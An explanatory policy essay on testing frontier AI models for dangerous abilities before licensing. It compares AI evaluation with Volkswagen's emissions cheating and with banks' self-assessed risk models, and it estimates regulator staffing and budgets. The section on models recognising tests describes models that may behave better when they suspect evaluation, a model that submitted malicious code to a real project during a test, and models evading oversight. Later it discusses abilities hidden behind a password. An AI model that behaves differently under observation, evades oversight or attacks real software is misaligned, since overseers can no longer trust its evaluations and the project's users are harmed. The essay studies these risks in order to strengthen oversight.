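American regulators approve new cars partly on the basis of a laboratory emissions test, which Volkswagen's diesels passed for years. A driver follows a published pattern of speeds with the car on rollers while instruments analyse the exhaust.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test how such cars performed on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests. The engineers fitted portable instruments to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, and tested two of the three in the California regulator's laboratory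 for comparison.

Both Volkswagens met the limits in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW mostly stayed within the standard. The award for the whole project was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The university already specialised in this work, so a newcomer would probably have had to spend more on equipment.

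Volkswagen had installed software that recognised an emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. The laboratory's readings were therefore accurate, and an auditor could have checked every certificate without finding an error. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) own laboratory tests of a few dozen vehicles a year had not revealed the problem either.

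The independent road measurements exposed a problem with Volkswagen's diesels but did not prove that the company had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and they still did badly. The company confessed in September 2015 because officials would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

### Banks that measured their own risk

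Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses. Under the Basel II rules, which an international committee of bank supervisors agreed in 2004, the amount depended on how risky the loans were:

capital required = 8% × loans × risk weight

A large bank could use its own models to calculate the risk weights if its supervisor approved the models. On €100 billion of loans, a model that lowered the average weight from 50 to 30 per cent would cut the capital requirement from €4 billion to €2.4 billion. Banks therefore had a reason to prefer models that gave low estimates of risk.

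A supervisor could check that staff had followed the approved method. Checking the resulting risk estimates was much harder, because good borrowers rarely default. Suppose a bank estimates that each of 500 loans has a 0.1 per cent chance of default in a year, when the true chance is 0.2 per cent. If the defaults are independent, the bank still has a 37 per cent chance of having none that year, so one year's results provide little evidence about whether the estimate is right.

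In 2013 the committee published an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. Their estimates differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10 per cent, though most banks' ratios stayed closer to it. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, the economists Behn, Haselmann and Vig later compared German banks' estimates with actual defaults and found that the estimates were too low. The banks had also charged higher interest on loans assessed by their own models, which suggests that they knew more about the risk than they had told their supervisors.

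Having examiners on the premises did not solve this. In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase adopted a new model that halved its estimate of what one trading unit might lose on a bad day, from $132 million to $66 million. The bank had told its resident examiners about the model, and they did not challenge it. The unit lost about $6 billion that year. The bank later found a spreadsheet error that had made prices appear less volatile than they were.

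Tests for catastrophic abilities in AI are hard to check against real outcomes, because nobody can safely wait to see whether the catastrophe happens. They have more in common with banks' risk models, which supervisors often couldn't check until a crisis, than with Volkswagen's emissions figures, which critics could check by driving the cars.

### How evaluators test for dangerous abilities

Evaluators usually start with a particular harm, such as an attack on a company's network, and divide it into tasks they can score. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, grades hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an apprentice-level task as needing less than a year of experience and an expert-level task as typically needing ten or more years. For chemistry and biology, the institute asks models to write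 laboratory procedures and compares the results with those of people with doctorates.

Another method is to give one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, and see how far each gets with a laboratory task. This comes closest to measuring what a licensing official wants to know. But such trials are slow and expensive, and the volunteers have to work with harmless substitutes for real pathogens.

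Evaluators try to get the best possible performance from the model. They ask the developer for a version without safeguards, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. They also vary the prompts, add software tools and allow repeated attempts. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators may then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning. This reading can show whether the model solved a task by trying every possibility, or failed one because the question was faulty.

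A high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but evaluators may get a low score only because they didn't find the right method. Models' scores on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests consistently rose when testers gave the models better tools, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. This matters for licensing because a developer seeking approval will nearly always rely on a low score.

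### When a model recognises the test

Some models can tell that someone is testing them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models about a thousand transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. When comparing one transcript of each kind, the best model picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for people.

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but its good behaviour is harder to interpret. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute investigated and found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often wrote that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may behave better when they suspect a test. Mythos 5 did not attack less when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, so a belief that the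 scenario was fake probably doesn't explain all of its behaviour.

Models have also become better at evading the systems that developers use to oversee them.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, so somebody could have reported it and investigators could find documents about it. But a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the company intending it. Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on real conversations. They can also compare the results with the model's behaviour after a limited release, the closest equivalent to a road test, although even that may be too risky for the worst dangers.

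### What governments test before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the American counterpart of the British institute. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models and some on versions with weaker safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. All the major American developers had agreed to take part. A minister told the House of Lords that Britain's institute has tested more than 30 models and had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

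Neither body can stop a release. According to Westminster Brief, the British MP Anneliese Dodds objected that the institute's analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Tests for weapons and hacking probably would not have predicted that, and the institute could not have blocked Grok even if they had.

President Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a separate, voluntary review of up to 30 days. It calls for a classified test of hacking ability and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models the review covers. A model that is dangerous only because of the biological information it can provide could fall outside the review.

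Officials finished the framework in August and showed it to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had decided not to publish the framework, which was still secret on 10 September.

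Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training models to pass them, but it also means outsiders can't judge whether the questions are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish its methods and what it does with the results.

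In June, US officials told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). A licence applicant could reasonably worry that politics would affect its test results.

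### Deciding on weak evidence

People who favour institutional enforcement can reply that officials can decide without precise measurements. If the law puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as drug law does, an official can refuse to license a model because the evidence is weak. The official can also require a margin of safety or limit what goes into the model.

Suppose Fennimore's framework sets the 20 per cent limit on the mock weapons task described earlier, and its model scores 14 per cent. If better prompts and tools have tended to raise such scores by half after release, the regulator could set the limit for the developer's test at

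20% ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13.3%

and refuse the model. Bank regulators adopted a similar safeguard. Under rules agreed in 2017, a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula gives. Another rule requires capital of at least 3 per cent of a bank's total exposures, however safe the bank believes they are.

A cap on training compute resembles that 3 per cent rule, because officials can apply it without knowing how dangerous a particular model is. They could also restrict training data, for example by excluding certain virology papers, and auditors could check the list of files. The AI Security Institute found that such filtering worked well for downloadable models of proteins, but that further training might undo its effect. It had to test models to learn this, so limits on inputs don't remove the need for measurement, though they let a regulator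 do some of it in advance, for many models at once.

All these rules will block some safe models. Suppose officials review 400 models, 20 of them dangerous. With a lenient pass mark, they stop 16 dangerous models and wrongly block 38 safe ones. With a stricter mark, they stop 19 dangerous models and block 152 safe ones. The stricter mark stops three more dangerous models but blocks 114 more safe ones, or 38 for each. It is worth adopting only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 38 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

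Blocking a model may be an easy choice if the danger is a pandemic. The choice is harder if the danger is hacking, because the model might have helped defenders find software flaws before criminals did.

Nobody knows the real error rates of today's capability tests. Researchers can roughly estimate them by training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then testing whether evaluators who don't know the password can bring the ability out. If a team finds only 12 of 20 hidden abilities, officials should not treat its failure to find an ability in a licensed model as strong evidence that the ability is absent. But planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

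Someone also has to decide when evidence is too weak. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Five Democratic senators then asked the White House what standards it was using, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision.

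The government showed that it could act quickly without precise measurement or a licensing law, but the companies could not tell what evidence would have satisfied it. A licensing law could say in advance who must run the tests, how long they must keep trying and which versions of the model they must have. Officials would still need enough expertise to recognise a half-hearted attempt. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a regulator can require transparency without being able to assess what it receives.

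### The staff and access a regulator would need

Suppose five developers each submit four major models a year, and checking each model takes eight specialists six weeks. The checks would take 960 person-weeks a year, or about 22 specialists working 44 weeks each. The specialists would repeat some of each developer's tests and run harder ones.

Designing the tests takes more people than running them. IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISI would need $24.6 million a year to develop evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000. If all the money went on such employees, it would pay for about 70 people to develop evaluations and standards and 39 to run evaluations and monitor the field. The British institute has a similar number of technical staff, just over 100 according to DSIT, the ministry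 it belongs to.

A regulator should probably plan to keep its test designers, although IFP expects a test to last many years before it needs a major update, which would free them for other work. In the British results, models could do an apprentice's hacking tasks in 2023 and had begun to complete an expert's by 2025, so a test that was difficult one year could be nearly useless two years later.

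| American centre's budget | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Available in 2026 | About $15 million |
| Minimal version, as estimated by IFP | $26 million |
| Government's request for 2027, according to NIST (2026), its parent agency | $28 million |
| Fully equipped version, as estimated by IFP | $84 million |

The 2026 budget would pay for about 43 technical employees if the centre bought no computing and hired nobody else. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

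The industry could easily afford even $84 million a year. Split among five developers, that would cost each about $17 million a year, while Anthropic alone expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on its evaluation project with Accenture. A levy could raise the money, provided developers had no say over the budget. Hiring may be harder, because most of the British institute's job offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, and the same people could earn far more at the companies they would be checking.

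The staff would also need more access from the developer than an ordinary customer gets. Besides the files an auditor would see, they would need the model with its safeguards off, a way to confirm that it was otherwise the version planned for release, and the results of every test the developer had run, including unfavorable ones. They would also need enough computing power to repeat tests many times, since a model that fails at a task once may succeed on the fiftieth attempt.

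Time may be the tightest limit on testing. In August the White House encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public release, Axios reported. That helps officials test what customers will get, but leaves little time to investigate a surprising result. To fit the same work into 30 days, the team of eight would have to grow to about eleven, and adding people can't speed up some experiments. A licensing law could pause the review deadline whenever a developer withheld something the testers had asked for, and let officials extend the review if they found an ability the developer had missed.
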